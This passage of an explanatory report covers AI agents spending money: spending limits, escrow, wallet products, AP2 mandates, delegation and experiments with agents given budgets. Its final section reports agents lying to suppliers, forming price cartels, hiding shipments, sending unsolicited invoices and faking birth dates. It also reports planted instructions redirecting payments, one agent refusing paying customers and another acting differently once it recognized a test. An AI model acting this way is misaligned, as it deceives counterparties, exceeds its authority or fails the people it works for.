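The signature limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. An agent making 50 one-cent requests a second would spend 5,000 dollars in less than three hours. The owner has to set a total limit in the agent's account or in the software that signs its payments.

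### Escrow

The shop could instead deposit $10,000 with an escrow company, which would pay the wholesaler once the goods arrived or return the money if they never did.

Escrow protects the wholesaler better than a prepaid balance does, because the shop cannot withdraw the money on its own. American courts also generally hold that a bankrupt buyer's estate gets only the buyer's remaining rights in an escrow account, such as the right to a refund if the seller fails to deliver. A wholesaler that delivers can therefore usually collect before the landlord. A court might still undo the arrangement if the shop set it up shortly before bankruptcy to secure an old debt.

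The drawback is that the money is tied up, and somebody has to decide whether the seller has met the conditions. A blockchain program can hold the money and release it when a courier reports a delivery, but it cannot check whether the jars contain good oil. Checking the oil takes an inspector or an arbitrator, who may cost more than a small order is worth.

| Arrangement | Who owns the money | Who can take it out | What the software enforces | If the principal becomes insolvent |
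|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid balance with a virtual card | The principal, usually as a claim on the provider | The principal, or the agent by paying with the card | Limits on amount, period and kind of seller | Creditors share the balance |
| Single-seller token | The principal, or a lender if the card is a credit card | The named seller, once | Maximum amount, seller and expiry | There is no fund, so an unpaid seller claims with the other creditors |
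| Blockchain account with a session key | The principal | The holder of the main key, or the agent within its limits | Whatever rules the owner put in the account | Creditors share the balance if they can get access |
| x402 payment | The principal until the payment goes through | The named recipient | Exact amount, recipient and time | Creditors share what the agent has not spent |
| Escrow | Usually the principal until the seller meets the conditions | The escrow holder, under the agreement | Conditions for release, if a program holds the money | A seller who meets the conditions can usually collect first |

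### ChatGPT Wallet and Walmart's Agent Profiles

The consumer products of late 2026 mostly restrict access to a customer's existing card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on 13 November a wallet for the company's agents, which are called dots, starting with American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026) describes how it works in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller sees her real card details.

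OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy without asking each time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Wagman thinks agents need this freedom, because one that must ask before every purchase is only a faster checkout button. But in her example of what can then go wrong, a user asks for a family holiday for up to 5,000 dollars, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

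A user who had to approve each booking might have noticed the dates. But by the twentieth purchase she might have stopped reading the approval screens, so requiring approval every time is not a complete solution either.

Other companies have also started by requiring approval. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Claude Duet, an agent Anthropic previewed in October, makes purchases only with the user's approval. With Stripe's Link wallet, an agent submits a spending request and receives the means to pay only after the customer approves the request, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*.

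On 21 October, Walmart announced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) and planned to launch them within a month. Agents had been signing in with customers' own passwords, which mixed the agents' purchases with the customers'. Each agent will instead have its own profile within the customer's account, and the customer can turn it off at any time. Customers will be able to choose between approving every purchase and letting the agent buy within a limit, such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars.

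Rijo (2026) points out in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* that Walmart did not say whether the limit applies to each order, each day or each month. With a 100-dollar limit per order, an agent that places ten orders a day could spend 30,000 dollars in a month. The limit also covers only Walmart and its Sam's Club stores, so the customer would need another control for what the agent spends elsewhere.

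Walmart compares adding a profile to adding another cardholder to a credit card. The comparison also works for liability, since the main cardholder usually has to pay for what the added cardholder buys.

### How a 100-dollar limit allows 5,000 dollars of spending

Suppose the shop gives its agent a card to buy packaging, with a limit of 100 dollars per payment. One day the agent malfunctions and repeats an order whenever the confirmation is slow. It also follows instructions hidden on a web page and buys from an electronics store. By midnight it has made 50 payments of 100 dollars, each within the limit, and the shop has spent 5,000 dollars.

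Of the 50 payments, 40 went to packaging sellers, including 25 to the shop's regular supplier. The agent made 15 of those 25 during opening hours. The table shows how much it could have spent if the shop had added further limits one at a time.

| Limit added | Payments allowed | Total spent |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 per payment | 50 | $5,000 |
| Category: packaging sellers only | 40 | $4,000 |
| Merchant: the regular supplier only | 25 | $2,500 |
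| Time: opening hours only | 15 | $1,500 |
| Cumulative: $500 a day | 5 | $500 |
| Borrowing: no purchases on credit | 5 | $500 |

The daily limit alone would have kept spending to 500 dollars, but all of it might have gone to the electronics shop. The category and merchant limits control where the money goes. A category limit is weaker because card networks classify the seller, not the goods. A supermarket may also sell gift cards, which a thief can easily resell.

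A limit of 500 dollars a day still allows 15,000 dollars in a 30-day month, so the shop also needs a monthly limit. One of Stripe's examples combines a limit of 100 dollars per payment with a limit of 1,000 dollars a month. The borrowing limit doesn't change the total in the table because the agent paid for everything immediately. It matters when the agent can order now and pay later.

How much a cumulative limit restrains an agent also depends on how the provider counts spending. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, daily periods start at midnight in Coordinated Universal Time, so an agent with a 500-dollar daily limit could spend 500 dollars at 23:59 and another 500 two minutes later. The running total can lag by up to 30 seconds. With a 30-second lag, an agent making two 100-dollar payments a second could spend 6,000 dollars before the total updated.

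A limit on one card does not help much if the agent can get another. Stripe lets a business set a limit that covers all of a cardholder's cards, but it also lets a business authorize an agent to create cards and new cardholders. An agent with that power could create ten cardholders, each with a separate limit. The shop should not let the agent that spends the money create cards or raise limits.

### Debts larger than the balance

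Even a perfect limit on payments would not stop an agent from making promises it cannot pay for. Suppose the agent has 500 dollars and signs ten one-year software contracts, each costing 50 dollars a month. The first month's payments empty the account, and the shop still owes 5,500 dollars over the next eleven months.

An expiry date on a payment token does not cancel a subscription. When the next payment fails, the customer still owes the money. Lago's billing software, for example, treats an expired or used-up token as a failed payment and sends the customer the usual reminders.

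Credit creates the same problem faster. The lenders Affirm and Klarna use Stripe's payment tokens, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), so a consumer's agent may be able to buy in instalments. Suppose a lender splits each 400-dollar purchase into four payments of 100 dollars, with the first due immediately. An agent with 500 dollars in its account could make five such purchases in a day, buying 2,000 dollars of goods and leaving its user owing 1,500. A limit on money leaving the account would catch this only after the agent had taken on the debt.

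Card payments can also grow after the bank approves them, because the bank authorizes an expected amount and the final charge usually follows one or two days later. In an example from Stripe's guide for agents, a business authorizes a charge of 75 dollars and the seller later takes 92. If an agent made 100 such purchases with a prepaid balance of 7,500 dollars, the final charges would total 9,200. The business could dispute the extra 1,700 dollars, but it would have to do so within 110 days and might not win every dispute.

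Some sellers can also charge a card without getting approval first, which Stripe calls a force capture. Airlines have long done this for snacks sold during flights, when they could not contact the bank. A limit that works by declining approval requests cannot stop these charges.

The shop can deal with most of these problems by counting a commitment when the agent makes it, not when the money leaves. What the agent can still spend is then

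*money in the account − charges not yet final − unpaid orders − future payments already promised.*

If the account holds 10,000 dollars and the agent has 1,500 dollars of pending charges, 4,000 dollars of unpaid invoices and 2,000 dollars left to pay on subscriptions, the agent can spend only 2,500 dollars more. Katz wanted his public register to make this calculation for every agent. A private version would protect the shop, but the wholesaler could not see it.

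The calculation works only if the shop's software records every order. A card company sees card payments, but not an e-mail in which the agent promises to pay 14,000 dollars in thirty days. To enforce a borrowing limit, the shop has to route the agent's orders and acceptances through software that can block them, or give the agent no way to make them.

### Knight Capital and the duty to set limits in advance

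Stock traders faced this problem long before AI agents began making purchases. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost more than 460 million dollars after its software sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the incident in a 2013 order.

Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and that server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old function, so when customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server started the old function.

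That function broke a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter was supposed to stop it once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the system in 2005 and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

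The unexplained trades went into an account with a two-million-dollar limit, which might have helped if Knight had connected it to anything that could stop new orders. Employees watched the firm's positions on a screen that gave no automatic warnings. They made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too. They would have done better to cut off all orders before looking for the cause.

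The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its market-access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange to set financial limits in advance and automatically block orders that would exceed them. The limits must cover a customer's orders in total as well as the firm's own. Firms must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong and orders that seem to be duplicates. In 2013 Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

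When it adopted the rule, the SEC said that firms should count orders as they send them, without waiting to see which ones lead to trades. Fast software can create a large exposure before anyone knows which orders were filled. The firm must also generally control the limits, so a customer cannot raise them to trade more.

The rule does not apply to a shop that buys goods from wholesalers, and a shop hardly needs all of a broker's controls, but it could use the same method. If its agent had been able to send orders only through software that blocked any order larger than what remained of the 10,000 dollars, the wholesaler would never have received the order for 14,000.

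## Proving what an agent was allowed to do

A shop's software can block an oversized order, but the wholesaler sees only an order or a payment, not the software or the shop's instructions to its agent.

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer records the order, the agent's provider records the instruction, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the instruction. The user may have connected the agent to her account weeks earlier, and that general permission still lets it buy things when she wants only a search.

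People already shop through AI agents. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse agent and that purchases averaged more than 200 dollars. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorize payments.

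### Signatures and credentials

In most proposed solutions, the agent carries a signed record of what its user allowed. A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The signer signs a document with her private key, which she keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the document was signed with that private key and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not prove who used the key or whether that person had read the document.

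A seller also needs to know whose key it is. A verifiable credential is a signed statement from someone the seller trusts, such as a bank, that links a key to a person or an account. The holder can often show part of the credential, such as the last four digits of a card number, without revealing the rest.

### The mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated it on 28 April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure sign-in. Google also released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the user is away.

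AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate records what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate records how it may pay. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase. The table uses an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, in which an absent user lets her agent buy a pair of gold sneakers for up to 200 dollars.

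| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | One pair of the named sneakers, from a named seller | The user, or the agent's provider on her behalf | The seller |
| Open payment mandate | At most $200, to that seller, for that checkout mandate only | The user, or the agent's provider on her behalf | The user's wallet provider, the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
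| Closed checkout mandate | The seller's signed offer of one pair for $199 | The agent | The seller |
| Closed payment mandate | A payment of $199 to the seller from a particular card | The agent | The same companies as for the open payment mandate |

If the user is present, she needs no open mandates. She sees the final basket and approves the two closed mandates herself.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop attackers from planting instructions for an AI agent to follow, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires ordinary software, not an AI model, to show the user the terms and check the mandates.

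### One pair of sneakers, from instruction to dispute

The purchase goes as follows if the user is away, based on the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The user asks her agent to buy the sneakers for no more than 200 dollars. The agent drafts the two open mandates.
2. Ordinary software shows her the terms. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and in this example they expire after an hour.
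3. The agent finds the sneakers for 199 dollars. The seller signs an offer that states the item, the price and a 30-day return policy.
4. The agent signs the two closed mandates. Both contain a code computed from the seller's offer, which would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the size.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the user's wallet provider. The provider checks that the payment is within her limits and issues a payment token.
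6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller. The seller checks that they allow this purchase, and its payment processor checks the payment mandates before taking the money.
7. The seller and the processor each sign a receipt.

A seller that cannot tell whether an order meets the user's conditions can ask her to return and approve the final purchase herself.

Suppose the user later says she never ordered the sneakers. The card network can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the code from the seller's offer, and check that all the documents refer to the same purchase. If they do, the network knows that someone using the signing key approved one pair of these sneakers for up to 200 dollars. If the user instead complains that the seller sent the wrong size, the signed offer shows which size the seller promised.

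The value of this evidence depends on who signed for the user. Her bank can certify a key that she controls, or the sellers and wallet providers can trust the agent's provider to sign after she approves. In AP2's sneaker example, the provider signs, so the record proves that the provider said she had approved. If her dispute is with the provider, that is weaker evidence than a signature from her own key.

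AP2 does not fix how long companies must keep these records, how an adjudicator obtains them, or who wins the dispute.

### Repeated purchases and shared budgets

An agent could also try to use the same open mandates for two purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second purchase until it has a signed receipt rejecting the first. But software on the agent's side has to enforce this rule, which is a weakness in a system that treats the agent as a possible attacker. Wallet providers and card networks may reject the second purchase, but AP2 does not require them to.

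Checking a purchase against a budget requires a running total of what the agent has spent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives an example in which a user allows her agent 300 dollars a month for groceries and the agent first spends 70. If the next two purchases cost 90 dollars each, a fourth for 60 would bring the total to 310. That purchase would exceed the budget even though the grocer has done nothing wrong and the card still works. AP2 lets a user set a budget like this, and the companies that check it have to keep track of the total. If the agent uses two wallet providers, each may know only part of it.

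EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, proposed a solution on 1 September. Its draft framework describes shared "Intent Services", where companies involved in a payment could register what a consumer had authorized, look it up and update it after each purchase. EMVCo asked for comments by the end of that month and has not yet turned the framework into detailed specifications.

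### Visa's and Mastercard's protocols

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps a seller distinguish an approved shopping agent from other programs that visit its website. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its request and the seller checks the signature with the agent's public key. The seller also checks the agent against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent also indicates whether it is browsing or buying and whether its user already has an account with the seller, and it may include payment details.

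According to the Legal Context Protocol website, the agent signs the information about the customer with the same key it uses to sign its request. This signature proves what the agent told the seller about the customer, but not that the customer agreed to the purchase.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also lets sellers recognize registered agents and link them to customers, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes. Agent Pay uses payment tokens with controls on each transaction. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to prove that the customer gave permission. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) describes it as a chain in which the card issuer vouches for the user and the user authorizes the agent. Pico, who writes for a company with a competing interest, points out that this proves the agent had permission but not that it is trustworthy.

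Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, presents AP2 and Verifiable Intent as complementary. AP2 sets out how companies define a user's permission and pass it on. Verifiable Intent gives them evidence of that permission, which they can check without relying on one another's private logs.

| System | The agent's identity | The principal's identity | The scope of permission | The funds behind it |
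|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Proves that the agent holds the key named in the mandate, but leaves checks on who runs it to other systems | Proves it through a credential, or relies on the agent's provider | Proves the limits in the mandate | No proof |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Proves that the agent is on Visa's list | Gives the agent's signed statement | States whether the agent is browsing or buying | No proof |
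| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Proves that the agent is registered | Proves it through the card issuer | Proves the limits the user signed | No proof |

Sellers would rather not support each system separately. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are trying to make their protocols work together. Large companies have backed AP2, but as of 28 July the software company Lumar (2026) knew of no verified case of an outside company using it for real sales.

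### Agents that hire other agents

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent asks a freight agent to arrange delivery. The haulier needs proof that the shop, not just the purchasing agent, allowed this. The shop could sign a permission for the purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000, and the purchasing agent could sign one for the freight agent to spend $500 of that on transport. The haulier would check both signatures and confirm that the smaller permission fits within the larger.

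Proving what an agent was allowed to do is called authenticated delegation. AP2 could support it in principle, but the current version does not cover it. Engineers have proposed several methods in Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless updated. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) extends OAuth, which many websites use to give an app limited access to an account. The profile adds the agent's identity, task and limits, and the chain of agents through which the agent received permission. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* passes signed mandates down from a human principal.

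These chains can show where an agent's permission came from, but they do not automatically limit the total amount delegated. If the purchasing agent lets five freight agents spend 3,000 dollars each, every permission is smaller than the original 10,000, but together they allow 15,000. Something has to track how much the purchasing agent has already handed out. *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (2026) includes budget controls that could be used for this.

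### Taking permission back

A user may change her mind after signing. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished its task. An hour may be enough to buy sneakers that are in stock, but another AP2 example, buying shoes when the price falls below 100 dollars, could take months. AP2 also calls for agents to let users manage their active mandates. But if an attacker has taken over the agent and kept a copy of a mandate, deleting it from the agent's list may not be enough, because a seller that checks only the signature and the expiry date would still accept the copy.

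DAAP instead has companies check online whether a permission is still valid. Its revocations also cascade, so if the shop withdrew the purchasing agent's permission, the freight agent's would end too. However, a seller that cannot reach the online service must either refuse the order or risk accepting one made under a revoked permission. A separate July draft, *AAP* (2026), aims to spread the news of a revocation between organizations within a fixed period, though somebody would still have to bear the cost of purchases made during that period.

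A Roman owner who had told a merchant to deal with his slave could withdraw that authorization only by telling the merchant before the contract was made. The same rule would work reasonably well for AI agents. The shop would bear the loss from orders placed before it updated the online service, and a seller that failed to check the service would bear the loss from orders it accepted afterwards.

### Registering agents and the people behind them

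A wholesaler with an unpaid invoice cannot necessarily tell from an approved agent's key whom to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that present protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted that permission. For example, if a junior employee signs a mandate for 14,000 dollars when the shop allows her to spend only 1,000, her signature can be genuine even though she had no right to give the permission.

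One proposal is an independent register that would tie each AI system to at least one identified legal person. Whenever an agent acted, software would check the legal rules attached to it, and organizations would admit only registered agents. Visa's registry, by contrast, records the agents that one company has approved, and Katz's would show how much money each agent had.

A compulsory register would help most with agents whose owners want to hide. It would also give whoever ran it the power to shut agents out of the market, and might reveal who was buying what. PAP has no central register, which removes this gatekeeper but leaves each seller to decide whose signatures to trust. Even a complete register would only give the wholesaler someone to sue, and if that was a company with no assets, the wholesaler would still not be paid.

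US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, takes a more limited approach. According to Fortune, the bill covers agents that act for users under documented, limited and revocable authority, and would generally require them to keep records as they act. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for verifying that authority. It would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the final payment.

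### A perfect record of the wrong tickets

The main criticism of signed mandates is that they prove what a user signed, which may not be what she wanted. In one of AP2's own examples, a user asks her agent to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than 1,000 dollars. Software can easily check the price, but it can't check "close to the main stage" unless someone turns the phrase into a list of acceptable seats.

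If the agent leaves that condition out of the mandate, it can buy two seats at the back for 990 dollars. Every signature will be valid and every check will pass. The user will find it harder to dispute the purchase because she signed a mandate that allowed it.

AP2 partly addresses this problem by requiring the agent to tell the user what it understands her to want and get her approval before it buys anything. A user who sees only "two tickets, up to $1,000" could notice that the description doesn't specify seats, unless she has stopped reading approval screens. A detailed list of seats would protect her better, but she would have to study the seating plan, which she hired the agent partly to avoid.

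They also point out that the mandate limits the damage if the agent chooses badly. The user cannot lose more than 1,000 dollars on the tickets, as long as the agent cannot use the mandate twice. A spending limit would provide much of this benefit without any signatures.

Kaushik argues for these systems because they provide evidence. Banks, sellers and regulators need to know what the user authorized and whether the agent stayed within it, and he thinks a signed record they can all check is better than each company's private log. He is right about the shirt, because if the retailer had required a mandate to buy, an agent with permission only to search could not have produced one. The evidence would also help a user whose agent paid 1,400 dollars for tickets, since her wallet provider had the limit and should have refused the payment. It does little for the user with bad seats, who has to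 argue about a condition that nobody recorded.

AP2's stated aim is to provide evidence that helps payment networks set liability rules, but none of this evidence determines who pays. A network could decide that sellers bear the loss when they fail to check a mandate, or that the agent's provider bears it when the mandate omits part of the user's instruction. The second rule would give providers a reason to record instructions carefully. To apply it, an adjudicator would need the user's original request as well as the mandate, and the provider would have to preserve that request in a form it could not later alter.

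### What the wholesaler can read before it ships

Like the notice outside a Roman shop, a mandate lets a seller learn the limits of an agent's authority before dealing. It is harder to tamper with than the notice, which the manager could take down. An AI agent can choose which parts of a mandate to reveal, but hiding the list of approved sellers does not help it, because the check fails unless the agent reveals an entry that matches the seller.

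Unlike the Roman notice, which was public, AP2 divides a user's limits between different readers. The seller receives the checkout mandate, which lists permitted sellers and items. The price limit is normally in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet provider and the payment processor. This protects the buyer, since a seller that knew she would pay 200 dollars might not offer the sneakers for 199. But the seller has to rely on its processor to confirm that the price is within the limit.

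Ulpian protected a ship captain's suppliers partly because they had no time to investigate the captain. Software can check a signature in a fraction of a second, so this excuse may weaken. If most buyers used mandates, a court could reasonably ask why a wholesaler had accepted a large, unusual order without one. It would be unfair to expect sellers to ask for mandates now, when few can receive them.

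The Roman rule on loans for ship repairs suggests how far such a duty should go. The lender had to check that the repairs were needed and that the amount was roughly right, but did not have to supervise the captain afterwards. A wholesaler could likewise be required to check that the mandate covered its goods and had not expired or been revoked. It should not have to find out whether the shop needed the oil or whether the agent had understood its instructions.

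None of these checks shows that the wholesaler will be paid. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, from a related shopping protocol, says the payment mandate "protects funds", meaning that it protects the user's money from payments she did not approve. The mandate does not show that she has any money. If the seller charges a card at once, the card issuer's approval gives the seller some assurance. A wholesaler that gives thirty days' credit has only the shop's promise, and the shop could sign mandates for more money than it has.

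A Roman notice did not show what was in the peculium either. A modern bank could use the same technology to sign a statement that it had reserved 14,000 dollars for this order until the invoice fell due. The wholesaler could then ship the goods without knowing anything more about the shop's finances.

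## How AI agents have behaved when given money

Spending limits and mandates matter most when an agent uses its money badly. Since 2025, AI companies and researchers have given agents real or simulated money to see how the agents use it. Agents have become better traders, but some of the worst failures of 2026 had little to do with how much the agents could spend.

### A shop in an office

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Claudius's instructions included a starting balance, left blank in the published version, and stated that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Staff at Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesalers without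 telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it 100 dollars for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it said only that it would keep the request in mind, though the six cans cost 15 dollars online. After an employee jokingly requested tungsten cubes, it bought some and sold them at a loss. Employees talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

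The bankruptcy rule capped Claudius's total losses but did not prevent any of these mistakes. In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and had shops in San Francisco, New York and London. It had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this improvement to procedures that made Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

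Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so its approval was a poor substitute for a person's.

Claudius still accepted some odd proposals. An engineer suggested agreeing in advance on a price for onions in January. The two agents drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. They dropped the plan when another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The human check on purchases might have come too late to stop the deal, because the shop would have paid nothing until January.

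Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Another time, an employee convinced it without evidence that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that a man called Mihir had been elected to run the business, and the people overseeing the project had to restore Cash as chief executive.

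### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model 500 dollars and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by e-mail and sets its own prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Nobody approves the model's decisions, but the run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's two-dollar daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

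The table gives scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) and what the company observed about each model's honesty. Some of these observations are from the Arena version, in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
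| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. The best model in its table made about a quarter of that.

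Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning showed it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda. It told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked the first supplier for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the false price.

The lie saved money, but a shop whose agent did this might be liable for it, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's statement. Lying was also unnecessary for a good score, since the model that earned the most never lied. The instructions may have encouraged such conduct by telling each model that its score would depend only on its bank balance.

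According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games.

A model may behave differently if it thinks nothing is at stake. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after recognizing the test and recalling details from a paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's collapse was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. We therefore can't be sure that a model's timidity or honesty in the simulation would carry over to a real shop.

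### Agents that buy from other agents

Andon Labs designs the suppliers in a simulation like this. In a real market, a purchasing agent may face an equally capable seller's agent. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) to study such markets. Some of its agents buy services for invented customers and others sell them for invented businesses, without using real money.

The leading models of 2025 could make nearly the best possible purchases when the search results were ideal, but they did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to take the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. The shop's agent could honestly follow its instructions, stay within its $10,000 and still buy from the first wholesaler to reply instead of the best one.

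Microsoft also tested whether dishonest businesses could manipulate the buyers. When a business planted instructions in its text, buyers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all their payments to that business, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Newer models have replaced both, so the result is mainly a warning that two agents with the same budget and task can carry very different risks.

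Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 employees each a Claude agent with a budget of 100 dollars to trade real goods for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and after that nobody could intervene or approve a deal. Anthropic does not recommend using agents this way outside an experiment. The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, but people generally thought the deals were fair.

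Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus paid $2.45 less on average as a buyer and received $2.68 more as a seller, compared with an average price of about $20. People hardly noticed the difference and rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

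If the shop's agent overpaid by a similar proportion, it would waste more than 1,000 dollars of its 10,000-dollar fund without breaking any rule, and the owner might be quite satisfied with it. Telling the agent to bargain harder might not help, since aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices in the experiment.

### Real businesses in 2026

In the trials that gave agents the most freedom, the agents started with a bank account and an instruction to make money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on seven leading models that each had $300, an unlocked computer, an e-mail address and 72 hours. None of them earned anything from a customer. Most of them spent much of the time idle after telling their software to wait, and one waited for more than 40 hours.

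Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's public software projects for faults. When its e-mail providers blocked it for sending too many messages, it turned to Stripe, which e-mails anyone who is invoiced. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling 12,350 dollars, for work they had not ordered, after considering whether this was too aggressive and deciding it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 used the same method to send invoices totalling 81 dollars. It also collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them so many offers to rewrite their résumés that one complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents and cancelled the invoices.

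The seven agents started with a total of 2,100 dollars and spent only about 360, so capping each agent's spending at 300 dollars would have changed nothing. The limit on e-mail did restrict them, but they found another way to reach the same people.

Andon Labs began a larger trial on 30 November, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with 1,000 dollars per business (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

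GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of 89 dollars per business, but sold nothing. It refused to accept websites' terms on a business's behalf, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of 203 dollars, mainly because it advertised heavily. Gemini 4 Neon lost 256 dollars per business. It twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

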